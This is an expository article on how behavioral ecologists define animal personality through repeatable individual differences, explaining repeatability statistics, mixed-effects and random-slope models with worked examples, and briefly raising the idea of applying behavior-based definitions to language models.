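# Repeatability and Behavioral Syndromes: Animal Personality Defined by Behavior, and Its Use for Language Models

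## What behavioral ecologists mean by personality

Biologists use the term "animal personality" for differences in behavior between individuals of a population that persist over time and across contexts. For example, the funnel-web spiders that are quickest to attack prey are also quickest to attack intruders on their territory. The subject belongs mostly to behavioral ecology, the branch of biology that studies how ecological conditions and evolution shape animal behavior. Behavioral ecologists measure personality by recording the same behavior several times in many individuals and comparing the individuals. This method does not require self-reports, and their definition does not depend on what an animal thinks or feels.

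Such differences are puzzling because animals should benefit from adjusting their behavior to the situation, by feeding actively when no predator is near, hiding when one arrives, and attacking rivals but not potential mates. Behavioral ecologists long built their explanations around the best response to each setting. *The behavioural ecology of personality* (Dall, Houston and McNamara, 2004) observed that most of them assumed individual variation around the population's average was non-adaptive. Yet some animals are bolder or more aggressive than others wherever researchers test them, even where this seems to harm them badly. *Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004) gives the example of a fishing spider in which some females apparently attack every male they meet and so never mate. The biologists who described these females suggested that food is scarce for young spiders, so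 selection favors voracious ones, and the voracity persists into adulthood. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it shows why the field stopped treating individual differences as noise, since behavior that is harmful in one setting may come from a tendency that is useful in another.

### The definition and its vocabulary

*Animal personality* (Carter, Feeney and colleagues, 2012) gives the shortest version of the definition: differences in behavior between individuals that persist through time. This definition is operational, meaning that it specifies what to measure. A researcher who times how long each of fifty fish takes to leave a shelter, but only once, cannot tell which fish are usually bold and which were bold only that day. Repeating the test shows whether the fish differ in their averages by more than day-to-day variation would produce.

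Saying that differences persist across contexts takes a few more terms, and the usual source for them is the glossary of Sih and colleagues:

- Context: a functional category of behavior, such as feeding, mating, avoiding predators, caring for young, fighting rivals or dispersing.
- Situation: the set of conditions at one point in time, for instance a given level of predation risk, or the breeding season as against the rest of the year.
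- Behavioral type: how an individual tends to behave relative to others, for example more aggressive or less aggressive.
- Behavioral syndrome: a suite of correlated behaviors that reflects consistent differences among individuals across two or more situations.

Feeding with a predator nearby and feeding without one are therefore two situations within a single context. Fighting a rival in safety and feeding under threat differ in both context and situation. A syndrome is a correlation across many individuals, so it is a property of a population or a species. Each individual has a behavioral type.

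Researchers have to observe how many contexts a syndrome covers. Sih and colleagues reviewed studies that found correlations across several contexts and others that found correlations confined to one. In pumpkinseed sunfish, for instance, an individual's reaction to a threatening new object did not predict its reaction to a new food. It is also easy to confuse the persistence of an individual's type with the persistence of a correlation between behaviors. An individual may remain more aggressive than its neighbors for life even if the correlation between aggression and some other behavior disappears as the animals mature.

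An animal can have a personality and still behave differently in different situations. Sih and colleagues describe a study of streamside salamander larvae, which live with sunfish that eat them. The study compared the larvae's activity with and without cues from the fish. Larvae that were more active than others without the cues were also more active with them. Comparisons among full siblings also gave a positive genetic correlation between activity in the two conditions.

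Suppose three larvae spend 40, 30 and 20 minutes of an hour in the open when there is no sign of fish, and 20, 15 and 10 minutes when there is. All three respond to danger by halving their time in the open, but their order stays the same. In *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, Dingemanse and Wolf (2010) call this preserved ranking the key feature of consistent individual variation. Separate studies of the same species linked activity in the absence of predators to growth, and activity to death by sunfish, so the larva that grows most in a safe pool is likely to be most at risk in a dangerous one.

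### Self-report, ratings and recorded behavior

Psychologists can study people with self-report questionnaires, which ask respondents to judge how well statements about habits and feelings describe them. Researchers can then compare the answers with observed behavior. Adolphs and Xu (2024), in *Which animals have personality?*, point out that self-reports may be inaccurate or invalid, and that researchers studying other animals have only observation to rely on.

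*Rating vs. Coding in Animal Personality Research* (2010) compares two ways to turn observations of animals into data. In rating, a person scores an animal's general tendencies, usually from long experience with it. For *Examining personality dimensions in rats using a caregiver questionnaire* (2024), Brooks, Davidson and colleagues asked pet rat owners how well various adjectives described one of their rats. They applied factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, to 296 usable replies and extracted six dimensions, including tameness, shyness and aggressiveness. In coding, the observer scores what the animal does at that moment in a specific context. A standard example is the startle test on hermit crabs, in which the researcher disturbs a crab and times its recovery.

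Gosling (2001), in *From mice to men*, reviewed the literature on animals and concluded that ratings are generally reliable and show some validity. A rater who has lived with an animal for years has also seen it on far more occasions than a ten-minute test can cover. A standing objection is that the scores may reflect the rater's beliefs rather than the animal's behavior. For example, two keepers may agree that a chimpanzee is confident and sociable because they both believe that confident individuals are sociable, whatever this chimpanzee does. Uher and Asendorpf (2008) address this objection and the charge of anthropomorphism. They grant that ratings are open to bias but argue that researchers can minimize it.

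Behavioral ecologists mostly chose recorded behavior, partly for practical reasons. Nobody knows a wild salamander larva well enough to rate its character, but researchers can time the behavior of almost any animal that moves. Savazza (2025), in *Measuring Personality in Wild Small Mammals*, notes that biologists have identified personality in organisms from earthworms to gorillas. Recorded behavior also suits the field's research questions, because evolutionary explanations have to account for survival and reproduction. Time spent in the open brings a larva food and exposes it to fish, whatever its inner condition. Carter and colleagues describe the ecologists' approach as reductionist and the psychologists' as more holistic, and they attribute the difference to the two groups' research goals.

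Defining personality by behavior leaves uncertainty about which trait a test measures. A researcher may time an animal's response in seconds, but calling the result "boldness" is an interpretation. Carter and colleagues collected cases in which supposedly equivalent tests of boldness disagreed. In one case, a researcher gave the same guppies an open-field test (release into a bare, unfamiliar arena), an emergence test (time taken to leave a shelter) and a test with a novel object. Results from the first two tests correlated with each other, but neither correlated with the response to the novel object. A single test can also pick up several traits. Researchers have read the open-field test as a measure of fear, exploration, emotionality and, where they tested animals in groups, gregariousness. An animal forced into the arena is more likely to show fear or anxiety, while one that may enter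 freely is more likely to show curiosity.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty with further measurements. A hermit crab that recovers slowly from a fright might be shy, or it might be physically slow. Courtene-Jones and Briffa (2023), in *Boldness is not associated with dynamic performance capacity in hermit crabs*, tested the second possibility by measuring how fast the crabs could move. The crabs differed in their average recovery times, but those times were unrelated to their speed. This result rules out one alternative to shyness, but not others. Carter and colleagues recommend measuring each trait with several tests and checking which results correlate, though they warn that two tests may correlate partly because they use similar methods.

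A behavioral definition also leaves out thought and feeling, which many psychologists consider central to personality. Adolphs and Xu object that stable differences in running speed, a limp or a tremor are also individual differences in behavior, yet nobody would call them personality. They would reserve the word for animals whose behavior is rich enough to support inferences about several psychological processes, such as emotion and attention. On this view, monkeys and dogs qualify, fish and octopuses are borderline cases, and sea anemones do not qualify on present evidence, although other researchers have reported personality in them. They add that behavior should vary with circumstances if it is to reveal personality, because a response that stays the same across very different contexts looks more like a tremor.

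This dispute is partly about the word "personality". Some anemones consistently take longer than others to extend their tentacles after a disturbance, and an evolutionary biologist can study why, whatever the difference is called. The objection is stronger when a researcher calls recovery time "boldness" and then infers what the animal fears or wants, because recorded behavior alone doesn't support that inference.

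### How far the field agrees

Biologists also disagree among themselves about terminology, using "temperament", "coping style" and "behavioral syndrome" as well as "personality". *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation* recounts that reviewers have blamed this inconsistent vocabulary for holding back the subject. To measure the confusion, Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä (2022) ran a survey online and by email in early 2020, which they report in *Terminology use in animal personality research*. It was completed by 430 researchers from 38 countries, more than half of whom had led or supervised a publication on animal personality. The team also examined 88 articles from 2015 to 2019 that reported repeatability, the share of the total variance in a behavior that is due to lasting differences among individuals.

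Respondents chose among five definitions of animal personality from highly cited articles, and 43.5% picked "consistent between-individual differences in behaviour across time and/or contexts". No more than 17.7% picked any other definition. Respondents were more evenly split on what personality represents biologically, with 46.7% saying it represents only differences in individuals' average behavior and 38.6% saying it also includes limited plasticity, a restricted ability to change behavior with circumstances.

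Both readings have support in the founding literature. Sih and colleagues argued that if individuals can be sorted into more and less aggressive, their plasticity must be limited. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues reply that individuals can differ in their averages even when each is capable of the full range of behavior. The invented salamander figures support this reply. The most active larva spent 20 minutes in the open when fish were present, but the figures don't show that it was unable to hide for the whole hour. Limited plasticity is one possible explanation of a persistent difference, and including it in the definition assumes something that needs evidence.

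Repeatability divided people further, and published practice did not match what researchers said when asked.

| What repeatability reflects | Researchers surveyed (430) | Articles with a clear interpretation (84) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences among individuals' averages only | 43.3% | 4.8% |
| Variation within individuals only | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| Both | 21.6% | 70.2% |

The remaining respondents gave some other answer or none. Some of the gap between the columns could be there because the team, when classifying the articles, counted the common phrase "consistent individual differences" as referring to both levels. They repeated the analysis counting it as among-individual only, and report that their conclusions held.

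The confusion affects results as well as wording. Repeatability is higher when individuals differ more from one another, and also when each individual varies less around its own average. Only a third of respondents recognized that when one group of animals has a higher repeatability than another, you can't tell from that figure alone which of these is responsible. Of the 17 articles that clearly interpreted such a comparison, 8 reported the separate variances needed to check it. The definition also depends on repeated measurements, but 31% of those who had published in the field said they had used single measurements per animal. And 27% of respondents thought a single measurement was acceptable if the behavior is known to be repeatable, which would be true only if repeatability were perfect.

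The respondents were volunteers choosing among fixed wordings, and 16 of them complained about the wording, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. However, the articles show similar disagreement. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues propose that researchers state whether a claim concerns variation among individuals or within them, which would take little effort.

### Terms for language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Its weights are numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. Developers usually put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's messages. A conversation is a series of messages and replies that the program processes as a single growing text. Sampling is the random draw of each next piece from the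 computed probabilities, so the same input can produce different replies. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A language model, unlike a salamander, can answer a personality questionnaire fluently, so self-report is the easiest kind of data to collect. Would it be better to ignore self-report and define personality by consistent differences in what models do?

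## Repeatability and how it is estimated

Repeatability, written R, puts a number on how consistently individuals differ. Let A be the among-individual variance, which measures how far individuals' averages lie from one another, and let W be the within-individual variance, which measures how much an individual's scores scatter around its own average. Then:

R = A / (A + W)

If R is 0, knowing which animal produced a score doesn't help predict it. If R is 1, each animal gets the same score every time, and the animals differ. R is also the expected correlation between two scores from the same individual. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation* that the statistic is better known outside biology as the intraclass correlation.

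Engineers first used repeatability to check how accurately a machine filled bottles or cut screws. A screw's width doesn't change between measurements, so W is only measurement error. An animal's behavior does change, so *Repeatability for Gaussian and non‐Gaussian data* (2010) describes the non-repeatable share, 1 − R, as the sum of measurement error and flexibility, but R alone cannot separate the two.

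Evolutionary biologists also estimated R because natural selection can change a trait only if individuals differ in it and offspring inherit some of the difference. Wilson (2018), in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*, explains that R usually sets an upper limit on heritability, the share of variance due to inherited genetic differences. A researcher who can't trace family relationships can at least estimate R to find out whether there is any consistent variation to inherit.

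### The random-intercept model

Researchers usually estimate A and W with a mixed-effects model, a form of regression for data in which several observations come from the same individual. The simplest version is the random-intercept model:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the score of individual i in test j, and β₀ is the population average. The random intercept, αᵢ, is the difference between individual i's long-run average and β₀, and εᵢⱼ is the difference between this score and the individual's average. The model assumes that the α and ε values are each normally distributed around zero, with variance A for the α values and W for the ε values.

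When every individual takes the same number of tests, you can estimate both variances by hand. Suppose four fish each take a boldness test twice:

| Fish | First test | Second test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 18 |

The overall average is 15. The variance of the four averages would overstate A, because averages of only two tests differ partly by chance. Analysis of variance removes the chance part:

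1. Among fish, the squared distances of the averages from 15 are 9, 1, 1 and 9. Their sum, multiplied by two tests per fish, is 40. Dividing by 3 (the number of fish minus one) gives a mean square of 13.33.
2. Within fish, every score lies 2 points from its fish's average, so the eight squared distances add up to 32. Dividing by 4 (eight scores minus four averages) gives a mean square of 8, which is the estimate of W.
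3. The among-fish mean square estimates W plus twice A, since each fish took two tests. A is therefore (13.33 − 8) / 2 = 2.67.

R is then 2.67 / (2.67 + 8) = 0.25, so about a quarter of the variance in these scores comes from lasting differences among the fish.

Putting the two mean squares directly into the formula for R gives 13.33 / 21.33 = 0.63, two and a half times the correct value. Lessells and Boag (1987), in *Unrepeatable repeatabilities*, warned that several published papers had miscalculated R. They showed how to check a published value from the F ratio, which is the among-group mean square divided by the within-group one. With n tests per individual, R = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n). In this example F is 1.67, so R is again 0.25.

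Four fish are too few to support a conclusion. If the fish had no lasting differences, chance would still produce an F ratio this large about 31% of the time. Small studies of real animals have the same problem. *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts* (2023) measured how many trials nine grackles needed to reverse a learned preference, with 6 to 11 reversals per bird. It reported an R of 0.13, with a 95% credible interval from practically zero to 0.43. The estimate was higher than expected from birds performing at random, but the true value could be negligible or fairly high.

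Repeatability (R) can also vary widely between behaviors of the same animals. In *Among‐individual behavioural variation in the ornamental red cherry shrimp, Neocaridina heteropoda* (2024), the distance shrimp traveled in an open-field test had an among-individual variance (A) of 0.616 and a within-individual variance (W) of 0.368, for an R of 0.63. Their distance from the wall in the same test had an A of 0.153 and a W of 0.759, for an R of 0.17. In a second test, the time shrimp took to reach food showed no detectable among-individual variance, so its R was zero.

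### What to include in the total

Real data have more sources of variance than the fish example. Observers differ, years differ, and temperature affects activity. Nakagawa and colleagues call repeatability "ordinary" when there is only one grouping factor, and they distinguish several variants by how each treats the extra variance. Suppose lasting differences among individuals contribute a variance of 3, an extra source contributes 2, and the remaining scatter contributes 5.

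| Variant | Calculation | R | The extra source is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 3 / (3 + 5) | 0.38 | an artifact of the method, such as a change of observer |
| Unadjusted | 3 / (3 + 2 + 5) | 0.30 | a real influence on behavior, such as the year |
| Multi-cluster | (3 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 5) | 0.50 | a larger group to which each individual belongs, such as a nest |

Adjusted repeatability estimates how consistent the individuals would look if a single observer had scored them all. Unadjusted repeatability gives the share of the total variation in the population due to differences among individuals. Multi-cluster repeatability includes differences between nests in the differences among nestlings, so it is close to the estimate a researcher would get by ignoring nests. It makes sense only when each individual belongs to one group. A bird observed in five different years doesn't belong to any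 one year, so variance among years should not be included in the numerator.

Researchers often calculate adjusted repeatability without choosing to. Standard software prints the variances of random effects, such as individual identity, but not the variance due to fixed effects, such as temperature or sex, so anyone who calculates R from the printed variances leaves the fixed effects out. If temperature varies in the wild and changes behavior there, the resulting R describes animals at one temperature and is too high for the population as a whole. Nakagawa and colleagues consider it legitimate either to leave out the variance due to sex, which compares animals within each sex, or to include it, which compares them across the whole population. They recommend reporting every variance component so that readers can calculate either version.

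The choice can change the conclusion completely. Take the three invented salamander larvae again, with their 40, 30 and 20 minutes in the open without fish and half as long with them. The simple random-intercept model treats the drop that all three share as within-individual variance, and the hand calculation gives an R of −0.04, in effect zero. Adding the presence of fish as a fixed effect and leaving its variance out of the total gives 0.80. Keeping that variance in the total gives about 0.4. Yet the correlation between the two conditions is exactly 1, because every larva halves its time. Barbosa and Morrissey, in *The distinction between repeatability and correlation in studies of animal behaviour*, caution that researchers use the two terms interchangeably, which is sensible within a single context but can mislead across contexts. (Where individuals respond to the environment by different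 amounts, a model with random slopes is needed, and R then changes with the environment.)

Some corrections create repeatability where there is none. Physiologists often divide a measurement by body mass to allow for size. Wilson simulated a thousand data sets, each with 100 individuals measured four times, in which a trait rose with body mass but had no other lasting differences among individuals. Dividing the trait by mass gave a median R of 0.40, statistically significant in every data set, only because mass itself was repeatable. When he instead put mass into the model as a fixed effect, the median R was 0.007, and only 2.7% of the data sets gave a significant result.

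Counts raise a similar issue. If a researcher counts a fish's attacks for ten minutes, some of the variance in the counts arises because ten minutes is a short sample. Longer observation makes this sampling variance a smaller share of the total, which raises the highest R that the study can reach. Two studies of equally consistent fish could therefore report different values of R because one team watched for longer. To avoid this, Nakagawa and colleagues advise leaving the sampling variance out of the total in such cases.

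### How repeatable behavior is

Biologists usually quote a repeatability of 0.37 for behavior in general, from a meta-analysis by Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009). In July 2008 they searched for studies that measured the same behavior in the same individuals more than once and reported R as an intraclass correlation. They excluded domesticated and zoo animals, as well as physical traits such as sprint speed. This left 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species. Most studies measured each animal twice.

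The 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.38 describes only the average. The estimates varied about five times as much as sampling error alone would produce, so the studies were not all measuring a single repeatability of behavior. The sample was also skewed toward courtship and mate preference, which accounted for more than three fifths of the estimates. Unadjusted values would have been lower, because most of the estimates were adjusted, as Nakagawa and colleagues note, to leave out the variance due to fixed effects, some of it biologically meaningful.

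Mating behavior, habitat selection and aggression were the most repeatable, while activity, mate preference and migration were the least. Mate preference may have low repeatability because a female's preferences can change with her age and condition, and because she might learn about the available males during the first test and choose differently in the second.

Mate preference also distorted the comparison between the sexes. Males were more repeatable overall, but 139 of the 148 estimates for mate preference came from females. When Bell and colleagues excluded that behavior, females were more repeatable (0.47 versus 0.40). They concluded that the evidence for a sex difference was inconclusive. They also found little support for the popular idea that invertebrates behave more rigidly than vertebrates, because the result depended on which behaviors they included.

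Bell and colleagues found higher repeatability in the field than in the laboratory, both in the full data set and in nearly every subset they tried. They had expected the opposite, because conditions vary more outdoors and should make each animal's behavior more variable. They suggest that a varied environment lets animals settle into different niches, which would increase the variance among individuals.

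Repeatability should fall as the interval between tests grows, because animals age, change condition and move to new surroundings. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between the 690 estimates from intervals of less than a year and the 69 from longer intervals, but without two large studies, repeatability was clearly higher over short intervals. A meta-analysis gives more weight to larger studies, and the average study measured only about 39 animals. Hoffmann measured courtship in 972 fruit flies and found low repeatability over a short interval, which lowered the short-interval average. Serrano and colleagues measured habitat choice in 1,318 lesser kestrels and found high repeatability (0.58) across years, which raised the long-interval average.

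Later work supports the result, even though removing two inconvenient studies might look like special pleading. *Novelty at second glance*, a meta-analysis of tests in which animals meet an unfamiliar object, also found higher repeatability in short-term studies than in long-term ones, although results varied a great deal even within a species. *Long-term repeatability of cognitive performance* (2022) followed about 30 Australian magpies over three years. Of the four abilities tested, associative learning and reversal learning remained significantly repeatable, while spatial memory and inhibitory control did not. The long-term estimates were lower than the short-term ones. A one-year cutoff is also crude, because a week counts as a short interval for both an elephant seal and a cricket that lives only a few weeks.

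### Repeatability over time and across tasks

Most of these figures come from repeating the same test. Individuals might keep their ranking less well if the test changes. Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018), in *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, estimated two kinds of repeatability for abilities such as learning and memory. Temporal repeatability compares an individual's performance on the same task at different times. Contextual repeatability compares its performance on different tasks that are supposed to measure the same ability. Squirrels, for instance, had to tell colors apart on a touchscreen and then with solid objects. The researchers assembled 44 studies of 25 species, mostly by asking colleagues for raw data, and obtained 213 estimates.

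Average temporal repeatability ranged from 0.15 to 0.28, depending on whether the model adjusted for test order, age and sex. Average contextual repeatability ranged from 0.20 to 0.27. No difference between these averages was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so changing the task did not detectably reduce consistency.

This result supports consistency across different versions of a learning test, but it doesn't show that an animal's behavior in one functional context predicts its behavior in another. Swapping a touchscreen for solid objects is a much smaller change than going from feeding to fighting. An animal that is consistently hungry or motivated might also do well on both tasks whatever its ability. The two kinds of estimate came mostly from different studies, usually with only two tests per animal, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference between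 them.

Cauchoix and colleagues also found that published estimates of contextual repeatability were higher than those they calculated from raw data, so averages taken from the published literature may be too high. Bell and colleagues looked for signs of publication bias in their own collection and found none. They did note that many researchers had measured repeatability as a first step toward genetic work and may have picked behaviors they already suspected were heritable, which could also have inflated the estimates.

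### Stable individuals and stable surroundings

An animal may behave consistently because its surroundings stay the same. If a researcher always tests one cricket in its exposed home burrow and another in its sheltered one, the two may differ reliably even if they would behave identically in the same burrow. Biologists call this consistency pseudo-repeatability. Niemelä and Dingemanse, whose definition Wilson quotes, use "true" repeatability only for differences due to genes and to irreversible effects of the environment.

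In 2017 Niemelä and Dingemanse tested how much this matters in a wild population of field crickets. They measured flight initiation distance, which is how close a threat can come before the animal flees. Some crickets moved between burrows naturally, the researchers moved others, and a third group had to stay where they were. For the crickets that changed burrows, the researchers could separate the effect of the individual from that of the burrow.

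| Adult crickets | Variance due to individual | Variance due to burrow |
|---|---|---|
| Moved by researchers | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Moved naturally | 17.2% | 10.3% |
| Kept at one burrow | 31.1% | not separable |

Keeping crickets in place nearly doubled the apparent repeatability. Among the crickets that moved naturally, individual and burrow together accounted for 27.5% of the variance, so most of the increase seems to be an effect of the burrow that was attributed to the cricket. Handling didn't seem to cause the increase, because moving the crickets had no detectable effect on the average or the variance of their behavior.

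Wilson objects to calling this bias. The 31.1% is a correct estimate of how similar a cricket's scores are when it stays at one burrow. He describes a population whose members rarely travel and live in patches of different quality, and argues that removing the differences between patches could be misleading, since those differences are part of how the animals live. In a territorial species, the patch an animal holds may depend on its inherited fighting ability. Wilson prefers to treat the two figures as measures of different things. The higher figure is right for predicting what a cricket will do tomorrow at the same burrow. But a claim that some crickets are bolder than others is usually about the crickets wherever they are, and the lower figure is more appropriate for that.

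The same mechanism might partly explain Bell and colleagues' field result. A wild animal tested repeatedly in its own territory has the same surroundings each time, while laboratory animals tend to live in surroundings similar to one another's. The mechanism may also help explain the effect of short intervals between tests, since an animal that is hungry, ill or dominant today is likely to be so tomorrow. Nakagawa and colleagues warn that short-term estimates therefore tend to overstate lifelong consistency.

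Change over time can also lower R. The formula has no term for such change, and *Using repeatability to study physiological and behavioural traits* points out that most studies ignore it. If every animal gets used to the test and reacts less on each occasion, the simple model counts that shared decline as within-individual variance, and R falls. The cherry shrimp covered a different amount of the arena in later tests than in earlier ones, possibly because they had become used to it, so the researchers included test number in the model.

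A trait that is repeatable in the laboratory may not predict behavior in the wild. Fisher, James and colleagues (2015), in *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others*, continuously monitored wild field crickets and repeatedly caught the same individuals for laboratory tests. Shyness, activity and exploration were all repeatable in the laboratory, but only activity and exploration predicted the equivalent behavior in the wild.

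### Dependence on the population

R describes a population, and the same animal can belong to a population with a high R or a low one. If the researcher in the four-fish example had caught only fish 2 and 3, their scores would be the same, with averages of 14 and 16, but the among-fish mean square would drop to 4 while the within-fish mean square stayed at 8. The estimate of A would then be negative, which researchers would normally report as an R of zero. R would fall because the sample lacked the timid and bold fish that made the differences large, not because either remaining fish was less consistent.

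R can be low even when animals behave predictably. Suppose all the fish of a species freeze for about ten seconds when a shadow passes over them, with small variations from one occasion to the next. You can predict closely how long any of them will freeze, but R is zero because knowing which fish you are watching doesn't improve the prediction. (If there were no variation at all, R would be zero divided by zero and so undefined.) R can also be high when individuals differ by amounts too small to matter, as long as each one varies even less.

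In real populations, repeatability can depend heavily on which animals are measured. In *Repeatability and consistency of individual behaviour* (2017), a study of harvest mice, boldness in adults had an R of 0.58 among females and zero among males. Among juveniles, activity in a maze had an R of 0.64 for males and zero for females. These subgroups were small and the estimates are imprecise, but a single figure for the species would have hidden the differences between them.

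We also can't tell from R whether all members of a population are equally consistent. The random-intercept model assigns every individual the same within-individual variance. Bell and colleagues think some individuals in most studies were probably more consistent than others. They cite work on rodents and birds in which aggressive individuals followed routines while less aggressive ones responded more to changes around them.

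### Averaging several tests

An R of 0.37 means that a single test is a poor guide to an individual, since almost two thirds of the variance in scores comes from something other than lasting differences. Researchers can improve on this by testing each animal several times and using its average. The average of n tests keeps all of the among-individual variance, but the scatter within individuals partly cancels out, and its variance shrinks from W to W/n. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variance that is due to lasting differences, is therefore:

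A / (A + W/n) = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula. With an R of 0.37 and four tests, it gives 1.48 / 2.11, or about 0.70.

| Tests per animal | Reliability if R = 0.37 | Reliability if R = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

So researchers can still measure individuals well when R is low, but they need more tests per animal. At an R of 0.15, the lowest of Cauchoix and colleagues' averages, they would need 14 tests per animal to reach 0.70.

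Averaging an animal's scores over several tests makes its measurement more reliable but doesn't change R, because R describes single tests. Consistent with this, Bell and colleagues found no relationship between R and the number of times a study measured its animals. For estimating R, they recommend testing more animals fewer times each. To identify which animals are bold, it is better to test each one more often instead.

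The formula assumes that the scatter in one test is independent of the scatter in the next. Ten tests of a cricket at the same burrow would average out its momentary fluctuations but not the effect of the burrow, so they would precisely measure the combined effect of the cricket and its burrow. To separate the two, the researcher has to test the cricket in more than one place.

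## Reaction norms that combine personality and plasticity

Some crickets may change their behavior more than others when they move to a new burrow. The random-intercept model cannot represent these differences, because it treats any change in behavior as either a response that all individuals share or random scatter.

A behavioral reaction norm is the line or curve that describes one individual's behavior as a function of the environment. In *Behavioural reaction norms* (2010), Dingemanse, Kazem and colleagues used this idea to join two subjects that researchers had usually studied separately. They treat an animal's average level of behavior (its personality) and its responsiveness to the environment (its plasticity) as complementary aspects of the same individual. If the reaction norm is a straight line, its intercept is the individual's behavior where the environmental variable equals zero,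 which researchers usually set at the average environment. Its slope is how much the behavior changes for each unit of change in the environment.

### The random-slope model

To estimate these lines, researchers add a second individual term to the random-intercept model:

yᵢⱼ = (β₀ + αᵢ) + (β₁ + bᵢ)xᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the environment in which individual i took test j, and β₁ is the population's average response to it. The random slope, bᵢ, is the difference between individual i's response and that average. The residual, εᵢⱼ, is now the distance between a score and the individual's own line, so its variance, E, no longer includes the plasticity that the line describes.

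The model estimates three quantities that describe how the lines differ: the variance of the intercepts (V₀), the variance of the slopes (V₁) and the covariance between intercepts and slopes (C). In environment x, an individual differs from the population's average by αᵢ + bᵢx. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so the among-individual variance at x is:

A(x) = V₀ + 2xC + x²V₁

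Repeatability (R) at x is then A(x) / (A(x) + E). A similar calculation gives the covariance between individuals' values in two environments, x₁ and x₂:

V₀ + (x₁ + x₂)C + x₁x₂V₁

Dividing this covariance by the square root of A(x₁) × A(x₂) gives the correlation, which measures how well individuals keep their relative positions when the environment changes.

For the three invented salamander larvae, x is 0 without fish and 1 with fish. Their intercepts are 40, 30 and 20 minutes in the open, and their slopes are −20, −15 and −10, because the most active larva has the most time to lose. V₀ is therefore 100, V₁ is 25 and C is −50. With fish present, A is 100 − 100 + 25 = 25, a quarter of its value without them. If E were 25 in both conditions, R would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The correlation between the conditions would still be exactly 1, because each larva spends half as much time in the open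 when fish are present. The lines draw closer together but don't cross, so individuals can differ in plasticity, and R can fall, without any change in their ranking.

### Equal repeatability without consistency

R can also be the same in two environments even when individuals' ranking in one doesn't predict their ranking in the other. Suppose a population of fish has an intercept variance of 2, a slope variance of 1, an intercept–slope covariance of −1 and a residual variance of 2. The among-individual variance in environment x is then 2 − 2x + x². At x = 0 it is 2, so R is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. At x = 2 it is 2 − 4 + 4 = 2, so R is again 0.5. But the among-individual covariance between the two environments is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the correlation is also zero.

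A population of only four fish can produce these figures. The table gives each fish's position relative to the population's average in the same environment, with the square root of 2 rounded to 1.4.

| Fish | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| 2 | +1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |
| 3 | −1.4 | 0 | +1.4 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Suppose the score measures boldness and x is the level of danger. A researcher who tests these fish repeatedly at x = 0 will find that fish 1 and 2 are reliably bolder than the others, while a researcher who tests them repeatedly at x = 2 will find that fish 1 and 3 are. Both differences are real and equally repeatable. But a fish that is bold at x = 0 is as likely to be shy as bold at x = 2, so neither researcher's results help predict the other's.

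Repeatability within a context therefore does not imply consistency across contexts. R at x = 0 is calculated only from scores in that environment, so it does not show how the same individuals behave elsewhere. The arithmetic is the same whether x stands for two levels of danger or for two functional contexts, such as feeding and fighting.

Pooling data from both environments doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a researcher tests the four fish many times at both x = 0 and x = 2, then fits the random-intercept model with the environment as a fixed effect. Their averages across the two environments are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, which have a variance of 1. The changes in fish 2 and 3 add 1 to the within-individual variance, making it 3. R is therefore 0.25, because fish 1 is always bold and fish 4 always shy. A reader might take this as evidence of a general tendency toward boldness, although the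 correlation between the environments is zero. Researchers interested in consistency across contexts have to estimate that correlation.

### Individual slopes in real animals

Real populations seem to fall between the salamanders and the four fish. Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro, in *Predation as a driver of behavioural variation and trait integration*, studied male guppies from six ponds, three of which had housed a predatory cichlid for two and a half years. They moved the males to individual tanks and, after a week, began filming each one for 20 minutes a day over two weeks. Starting the day after the move, they also timed how long each fish took to begin feeding. The final sample included 237 fish, 3,239 films and 4,188 feeding trials. The environmental variable was time since the move, so a fish's slope describes how its behavior changed as it settled in.

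| Behavior | R at the start: no predator / predator | Correlation between first and last day: no predator / predator |
|---|---|---|
| Distance swum | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
| Time in upper half of tank | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.32 / 0.40 |
| Time taken to start feeding | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.41 |

The correlations compare points on the fish's estimated lines, so day-to-day scatter can't explain why they are so far below 1, and many fish did change rank. But some of the estimates are imprecise, such as the one for feeding in the predator ponds, which has a 95% credible interval of 0.18 to 0.62.

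In the ponds without predators, the fish changed at different rates, yet the among-individual standard deviation of distance swum was almost the same on the first day (0.90) as on the last (0.92). The slope variance was only about 0.0044, on a scale where the total variance of the scores is 1. But the slopes are per day, so over 13 days they contribute 13² × 0.0044, or 0.74, which is nearly as much as the intercept variance of 0.82. The negative covariance cancels most of this increase, much as in the invented example. Interpreting a slope variance therefore requires knowing the units of x and the range it covers.

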